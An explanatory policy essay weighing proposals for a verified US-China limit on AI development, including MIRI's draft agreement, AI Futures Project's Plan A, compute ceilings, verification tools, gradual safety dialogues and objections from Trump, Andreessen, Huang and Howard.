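Export controls slow only China. Supporters of a verified limit want the United States to slow down as well, because an American laboratory could easily be the first to build an AI system that nobody can control. They argue that neither government would accept a limit alone, so the two must accept one together. And because neither trusts the other, each must be able to check that the other is complying.

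### Why neither country would slow down alone

A country that paused AI development alone would not stay ahead for long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper's rough estimate is that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

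AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, starts from a similar view. Its six authors expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. They do not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or use it to slow down. They would worry even if a company kept its AI under control, because a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months.

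An explainer for general readers by josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, treats the one-sided slowdown as a problem in game theory. A small example with invented numbers shows what checks would have to achieve. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Government races | 8 | 4 |

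Let *p* be the probability, in the government's judgment, that its rival will hold back. Then:

- Holding back is worth 10*p*.
- Racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 4.
- Holding back is better if 10*p* is greater than 4*p* + 4, which means *p* must be above two-thirds.

A government that would prefer both sides to hold back will still race if it is only 50% confident that its rival will do so. If inspections raised its confidence to 90%, it would hold back too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate.

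But the example assumes that winning the race is worth less than a shared limit. If the government valued winning at 12 instead of 8, it would race however good the inspections were. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests something like the higher number. The case for a verified limit therefore depends on leaders believing that superintelligence could ruin the winner too, and Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough. They think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a limit. To show that this estimate is not unusual, they cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

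The American public may be easier to persuade than the president. josefely cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, though many of them might still object to Chinese inspectors in the United States.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's proposal comes with a full treaty text, although its authors prefer to call it an agreement. It would sort training runs by size:

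- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer would need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.

This ceiling is very low. The European Union's stricter duties begin at ten times as much compute, and California's at a hundred times. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could lawfully repeat either run, though people could keep using existing models.

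To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how all of them are used. Police and intelligence agencies would search for chips using sales records, data on electricity use, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to these chips. Later, tamper-resistant functions in the chips might distinguish training from inference, reducing the need for visits.

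Scher and colleagues reject two easier options. The first is to track only new chips and let the old stock become obsolete. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which adding monitored chips does not change. The second is to let owners declare their chips voluntarily. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

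An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit others but is meant to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly, for example by moving a threshold. A technical body would coordinate the checks. An earlier MIRI version gave this work to a strong central authority, while the 2025 draft leaves most of it to the two governments and their intelligence services. That is probably more realistic, since neither government would rely on an international agency's findings about the other. Other countries would face pressure to join, starting with export controls and sanctions.

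The most unusual part of the draft would have governments forbid research on more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The paper calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that there is no alternative, because better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. A single invention can have a larger effect, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Only some thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so the paper argues that interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering could reveal most violations.

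The agreement would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. One condition for ending it might be several years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The proposal assumes that governments will not sign the whole draft at once, so it sets out stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

### Sixteen chips for five years

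The limit of 16 chips makes sense in relation to the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same assumptions as for the larger clusters earlier (10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, and 40% utilization):

- Useful speed: 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
- Time needed: 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Few cheats would wait five years, and their chips would be obsolete by then. But the same 16 chips would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so over those five years their owner could finish about a hundred runs that legally needed approval, with no inspector on site. The limit on chips therefore protects the ban, but enforcing the duty to seek approval would depend on honesty and informers.

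The five-year figure is also optimistic. H100s do lower-precision arithmetic about twice as fast, so a developer who could train with it would need only two and a half years. Ten owners who pooled their chips would need six months at the original speed, if they could get a training run to work over slow connections. Better training methods could shorten the time most. If the compute requirement kept falling to a third each year, it would be 81 times smaller after four years, and 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in about three weeks. This is why the draft pairs its chip rules with limits on research. Scher and colleagues warn that without those limits, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if it were possible.

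Large facilities pose the opposite problem because they could break the ban quickly. The 10,000-chip cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the entire run, so the paper calls for continuing access. A government that expelled the inspectors could also do a lot of banned training before anyone reacted. The paper considers destroying the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It rejects this option so that people can keep using existing AI, but acknowledges that this may be the wrong balance.

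### Plan A

*AI 2040* is a story about the years to 2040, and Plan A is the policy its governments adopt. Several of its authors also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to superintelligence ends badly. They describe *AI 2040* as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

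MIRI would stop the development of general AI. Plan A would let it continue where everyone can see it, in roughly this order:

1. Both governments declare their compute.
2. They pause training while they negotiate.
3. Training resumes, with AI research open to all. Compute and abilities grow quickly in the early 2030s.
4. In the mid-2030s, developers pause again, at models about as able as a human genius, and concentrate on alignment research.
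5. Companies deploy millions of these models, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

The first three steps follow hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. The later dates come from another summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), except for the 2040 date for superintelligence, which is in the original.

That second summary puts the share of chips under tracking at 98.5%, at audited sites that the plan calls "whitesites". In a podcast interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, said that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center.

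A 98.5% share of today's 20.2 million frontier chips leaves out about 300,000. If one secret project could gather and link them all, and they were as fast as H100s, it would pass MIRI's ceiling in a little over two hours. This is less of a problem for Plan A because its declared projects keep advancing, and Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. His argument is reasonable for the early 2030s but weaker for the pause in the middle of the decade, when a secret project would keep advancing while the declared ones stood still.

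The plan allows one to two years for developing the verification technology, and assumes that about ten years remain before someone can make powerful chips that nobody can track. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is a little less optimistic about the first figure, finding that governments could probably verify rules on data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan's own assessment classes core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. A pause agreed today would therefore be crude. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, thinks it would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites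 until better tools were ready. Customers would then lose the models they already use, which both proposals try to avoid.

Two later papers suggest starting smaller. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would still let an auditor tell 66% from 20%, but it would be far too large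 for verifying MIRI's ceiling.

MIRI's proposal would restrict research, while Plan A would make all of it public. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Open research is meant to let outsiders judge how safe the systems are and to keep any one company from gaining too much power.

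A reader of the launch post by AI Futures Project objected that somebody might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The objection is strong, since a consortium can enforce a ban on an algorithm only on chips that somebody monitors. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the dangers, though he was open to stricter rules if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm. AI Futures Project also concedes that Plan S, a stricter alternative described in less detail, "might even be better than Plan A".

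Publication also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. By the mid-2030s each side would have many more chips and a public list of powerful techniques it had promised not to use, and a government that quit could exploit both at once. Forethought calls this "dry tinder". This danger matters little if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. But if the chance of that is 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise keep AI from improving itself very fast, Plan A could make matters worse.

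One proposal for keeping both countries in the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would be able to destroy the chips the other had added since the deal, so neither would gain much by leaving. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Or the United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. Neither government seems likely to agree to this today.

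Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would make decisions. MIRI's council would at least give them a place to do so, although a council of two could easily deadlock.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the team that proposed Plan A gives something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and sees about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if it does.

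### Why the proposed ceilings differ a thousandfold

Other researchers would set the ceiling on training much higher than MIRI would. Al Ramiah proposes 10²⁵ FLOP, and Miotti and Aguirre propose 10²⁷. The table shows how long a developer would need to reach each ceiling at 40% utilization.

| Proposal | Ceiling | With 1,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
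| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 290 days |

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and much of the gap between the proposed ceilings comes from different views of how bad it would be to set one too high or too low. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because they think setting it too high could be fatal, while setting it too low would only waste an opportunity. A higher ceiling makes more sense to someone who expects the danger to begin well beyond today's models and wants the benefits of the models in between.

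Progress in methods can also account for a large part of the gap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a thousandfold drop takes a little over six years. A 10²⁴-FLOP model trained in early 2033 might then match a 10²⁷-FLOP model trained today. Two people could agree on which abilities are too dangerous and still propose very different limits, because one was thinking of this year's methods and the other of the next decade's. A ceiling would also permit more capable models each year unless governments kept lowering it or restricted research.

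A low limit is harder to check, though. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which 1,000 hidden chips could supply in a month. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours, so a cheat would need either a data center the size of the world's largest or a very long time. Losing track of a few thousand chips would therefore undermine enforcement of MIRI's limit but not of the higher one.

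Plan A defines its mid-2030s pause by what models can do, so it needs no numerical limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders also proposed capability limits.

### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They still consider an agreement with these drawbacks better than a race.

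The halt could last decades, and the lost benefits could be very large, since better general models might speed up progress in medicine and many other fields. The paper argues that societies already accept strict rules against much less likely disasters, as in the nuclear industry. That argument depends on the 10% risk estimate. If the true risk were one in 10,000, decades without better AI would be much harder to justify.

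A five-year halt would cost less, and the paper agrees that it might reduce the risk substantially. It still recommends preparing for a longer halt, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do it, but the paper argues that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. It also argues that better defenses would not be enough. Even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer network, attackers might get capable AI first, and biological weapons may always be easier to use than to stop.

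Plan A would sacrifice fewer benefits because AI would keep improving. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that the amount of safety work done during a slowdown matters more than how long the slowdown lasts.

Both proposals would end the American lead. MIRI's would freeze the frontier, so China could catch up but go no further, and Plan A would publish the research that keeps American companies ahead. MIRI estimates the lead at only about six months and considers it a poor reason to risk extinction. Senator Banks, who wants lasting American dominance, would be unlikely to agree, as would anyone who thinks six months could decide a war.

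Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn things they should not. MIRI hopes that functions built into the chips will reduce the need for visits, and it wants the least intrusive methods for checking on researchers. Under Plan A, there would be less to hide because the research would be public anyway, but customers' data and military work would still need protection. Friedman objects that any such system still requires each side to trust that the other will not use inspections for spying.

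The risk of authoritarian abuse is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. A government that knows where every large group of chips is, approves training runs and keeps track of AI researchers could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared control could limit abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would have acquired these powers long before anyone needed protection from it.

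The limits would leave home computers alone, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A on this point but reports an exception. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, someone might be able to buy enough of it for a secret project. According to the post, governments might then have to cap sales of ordinary consumer chips, with tradable permits, or require manufacturers to redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

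## The case for lesser agreements first, and the case for none

A verified limit on compute would require inspection tools that nobody has finished building and more alarm than either government has shown. Some experts who take the dangers seriously would therefore start with smaller agreements and develop the tools in the meantime. President Trump opposes slowing AI at all, as do some investors and researchers, though their reasons differ.

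### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the gradual approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. Instead, each government would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each side do this better and show it what the other was doing. Without talks, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race.

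The approach doesn't depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, the Americans can't simply believe them, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That is evidence of competence, but it doesn't show whether anyone will act on what they know.

Sharing tests can also teach a rival how to build the ability being tested. Sheehan proposes sharing only what improves safety far more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The rule is sensible, but officials would have to rely on judgment because there is no agreed way to measure either percentage.

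Supporters of talks disagree about how much the talks should try to achieve. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for a regular exchange between technical experts that would involve no bargaining and would exclude export controls and open-source policy. They cite a more ambitious proposal from Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, who thinks the talks should seek some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

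The official talks in Geneva in 2024 are a warning to both camps. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to trade. Ryan Hass, a former American official, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor preparation.

### What the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue has achieved

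Unofficial talks have lasted much longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought together American and Chinese experts since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds of talks. The participants cannot make commitments for their governments, which makes it easier to try out ideas.

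Their best result concerns nuclear weapons. By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use them, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi made the same promise seven months later. This shows that unofficial talks can reach a position both governments will accept, though the order of events does not prove that the experts persuaded the presidents.

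Progress on other subjects has been slower. In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). That November they used specific scenarios to discuss how to sort risks into tiers (Tsinghua CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue*, 2025). In February 2026 they were still clarifying the vocabulary of "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"*, 2026).

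The years of work on a glossary are useful because the two teams' definitions differ in ways that would matter in an agreement. The teams publish separate glossaries instead of compromising on one. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), loss of control means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition and proposed a broader one. That definition also covers a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended, even if they could still switch it off, and terrorists using AI to learn about weapons, which most Western experts would call misuse.

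If both governments promised to report every loss of control, China could expect a warning about a terrorist's conversation with an American chatbot, while American officials would see no duty to send one. Each side could then accuse the other of bad faith.

"Catastrophic" is no easier to define. The American glossary limits it to events that permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people (about 68 million in the United States) or immediately disable half its infrastructure or livable environment. California's law uses it for an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

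### Tests, threats and alerts

Once the terms are clear, the two countries could compare how they test models. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that this doesn't require similar laws. Each side would learn which dangers the other tests for and how well, but not whether a particular company had run the tests or how its unreleased models had scored.

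In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes shared guidelines on what models should refuse to do, so that criminals cannot switch to whichever country's models are more permissive. The two governments would also exchange information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. This could expose cross-border plots. But neither government is likely to report its own hackers, and guidelines on refusals do little about open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards.

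In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), the deputy director of CISS, suggests starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies for emergencies, which would be easier to arrange than a full crisis mechanism. Xiao points out that companies and universities have most of the expertise while governments have the authority, so a contact also needs a quick way to reach the experts. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would add a joint review after each incident. A review could reveal much more than an alert, but only about incidents that a government had chosen to admit.

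Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

### Building verification before anyone needs it

None of these exchanges would show what a rival's chips were doing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, therefore wants the United States to start building verification tools now. In August 2026 it published 23 recommendations in response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. The institute estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology.

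The institute wants the federal testing center and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would fund prototypes, lend hardware to researchers and build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. A contest would test the prototypes against teams trying to cheat. Each team would run real AI work on a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would supply some of the evidence that chip tracking still lacks.

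American intelligence agencies would meanwhile look for large computing sites abroad, because a perfect meter in a declared data center reveals nothing about an undeclared one. In the official dialogue, the two governments would work on common guidelines for automated AI research. They would also discuss which verification tools they might use, and whether to inspect each other or hire a third party. (American and Chinese researchers have already written a joint paper on verification.)

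| Step | What it would reveal about the other side | What it would leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What it means by a danger | Whether it acts on the danger |
| Testing methods | Which risks it looks for, and how skillfully | Whether companies run the tests, and the results |
| Threat information | Criminal methods that cross borders | Its own government's operations |
| Incident alerts | Accidents it chooses to report | Accidents it hides |
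| Talks on verification | Which checks it might accept | Its present use of chips |
| Intelligence gathering | Some large computing sites | Well-hidden sites, and much of the work inside known ones |

The institute would use these tools to pace AI development, not to stop it. Governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. Even so, the institute's staff remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm bad regulation could do, as Fist, Khan and colleagues acknowledge in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They chose measures they think would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small.

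The institute also wants tighter chip controls, which it expects to give Washington more time and leverage. But by widening the American lead, the controls could make Beijing less willing to negotiate. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, China may regard proposals for a deal as covert containment and prefer to catch up before accepting restraints, as it appears to be doing with nuclear weapons.

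Time is a bigger problem for the gradual approach. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and verification tools could take a few years to develop even with serious effort. Small steps also may not lead to large ones. In reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings noted that a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has proved elusive. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may prove insufficient and says governments would then have to adapt quickly.

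### Giving up the American lead

Trump's objection to limits is that the United States is winning. Just after Xi's visit in September, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He held the same position in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the Shenzhen summit.

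Trump also doubts the danger, which he compared to "hoaxes" such as global warming. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies consider the AI companies' warnings overblown or self-serving. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the industry to slow down two days before Trump rejected the idea, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suspicion of their motives is reasonable, since leading companies might like to stop rivals from catching up, but a verified limit would restrict them too. Anthropic has endorsed a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

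Supporters of a limit reply that the US lead over China is small and will not last. The Institute for Progress puts it at about eight months, although the United States has roughly ten times China's AI compute. It estimates that a hundredfold advantage would add only several months, and that all available policies combined might extend the lead to a little over two years. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington cannot indefinitely keep China from getting more computing power and should therefore cooperate. On this view, the lead will become less useful in negotiations, so Washington should bargain with it while Beijing is still willing to make concessions in return.

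Much of this dispute is factual, and better evidence could show how long the lead would last and how dangerous the models are. But someone could accept all the supporters' facts and still refuse a limit, because they would rather pursue an American victory, despite the danger, than accept a safe draw. No inspection system would resolve that difference in values.

### The cost to medicine and growth

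The investor Marc Andreessen argued against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If better AI would find cures sooner, slowing its development means that some people will die before those cures arrive.

Whether that outweighs the danger depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better AI would prevent 4 million deaths a year, about one in 15 worldwide, and that a pause lasts ten years.

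- Lives lost to the delay: 4 million × 10 = 40 million.
- People who would die in an extinction: about 8 billion.
- Risk at which the two are equal: 40 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.5%.

If the pause removed only half the risk, the break-even point would be 1%. The 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider sufficient is far above either figure, while a risk of one in 10,000 is far below. So most of this disagreement is about how large the risk is, which nobody knows how to measure. Values also matter, because counting people not yet born makes extinction look much worse, and a patient who needs a cure within five years may reasonably care less about a small risk to everybody.

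Supporters also dispute how much a pause would sacrifice. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to existing AI, and the Institute for Progress argues that chips taken off risky research could go to scientific tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This argument is strong for a pause of a year or two but much weaker for one lasting several decades, because researchers would eventually exhaust what today's models can do.

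The burden would also fall unevenly across countries. Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue who favors gradual cooperation, warned in an essay published alongside Chan's that narrow restrictions could raise barriers for late-developing economies. Under a ceiling on training, a country that has never built a frontier model would be left using foreign ones.

### New customers for Chinese chipmakers

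At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls a failure. He said they had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. Huang profits from selling chips, but his argument does not depend on his motives, because customers who cannot rely on one supplier have good reason to pay for another.

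The best reply comes from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. China would need about four years to catch up even if it tripled its output every year and American output stayed flat. Chips are also scarce, and the institute argues that each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American users. Nvidia could probably find other buyers for the chips it isn't allowed to sell there.

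This is almost entirely a dispute about facts, and sales and production figures could settle much of it. Huang's argument is stronger against export controls than against a shared limit. If China accepted the limit too, Huawei chips and Nvidia chips would both count toward it, and a customer would gain nothing by switching. A supplier in a country outside the agreement would still be a problem.

### Permanent powers over computing

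The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power in a few hands. He reasoned that AI models are general-purpose tools, like computers, so a government that wants to rule out misuse has to control who may have them. The people allowed to have them would then become much more powerful than everyone else.

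Supporters reply that they would monitor large clusters, not personal computers, and that inspection tools could disclose very little of what they examine. In its report, the Institute for Progress suggests, for example, that an AI inspector could examine a company's records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory. The institute also points out that an unrestrained race could concentrate power, because a company that automated its research might keep for itself models far stronger than anything the public could use.

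Howard's worry becomes more serious the longer a limit lasts. The institute estimates that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need ten chips in three years, and enforcing a limit would mean monitoring small offices too.

Whether a narrow power stays narrow is partly a factual question, and the history of other surveillance laws offers some evidence. How much risk of abuse to accept to reduce the risk of disaster is a question of values. Someone who has lived under a police state may well answer it differently from someone who has not, even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

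## Would a limit on computing power limit the danger?

Rapid gains in training efficiency are a problem for any limit on compute, even a perfectly enforced one. A government could know where every AI chip was and what it was doing, and still allow a dangerous model that needed less compute than anyone expected. A training limit would probably delay more dangerous models, perhaps by a few years, but it would do little about the models people already have.

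### The case for counting FLOP

Compute has a large practical advantage because officials can calculate it before a model exists. A developer who plans to run 100,000 H100s for a month is planning a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the finished model can do. Testing the finished model may come too late if the model is easy to steal or dangerous to build at all. Frontier training also takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, as Scher and colleagues point out, so there are few such runs to watch.

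More compute also tends to produce a better model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The scale measures both the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. GPT-4.5, a larger model than OpenAI had trained before, has a capability of 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so the gain equaled roughly seven months of progress.

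### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The amount of compute behind a given ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from the same compute) at about sixfold a year. For a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today:

- Compute needed after one year: 10²⁵ ÷ 6 = 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Compute needed after two years: 10²⁵ ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

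The second figure is well below MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 290 days for the run today, but eight days at the second figure. MIRI's paper cites a slower rate, about threefold a year, while the Institute for Progress thinks the rate may be at least tenfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
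|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed ceiling would not last long.

But these rates may overstate how much a small secret project would gain. Many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, according to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. If most progress is like this, a ceiling would also deny cheats much of the benefit of new methods, and it would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

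Anthropic provided some evidence about current models on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Models below 10²⁶ FLOP fall outside California's definition of a frontier model and below South Korea's threshold. (Anthropic would still have duties in California if even one of its models exceeded the limit.)

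The news is also a problem for Plan A, which would publish new training methods on the assumption that governments could monitor any cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that this assumption may already be failing. The 300,000 or so chips that Plan A would leave untracked could finish a 10²⁶-FLOP run in about ten days, if one project could gather them all. A commenter replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its most capable ones may have used more computing power. That's a fair point, but it would help Plan A only as long as the truly dangerous abilities need the larger runs.

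Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by training many experimental models, which requires chips. A cap on a country's total chips would therefore also slow the search for better methods. Researchers could still do thousands of smaller training runs if the cap applied only to the size of each run.

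### Capability added after the main training run

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

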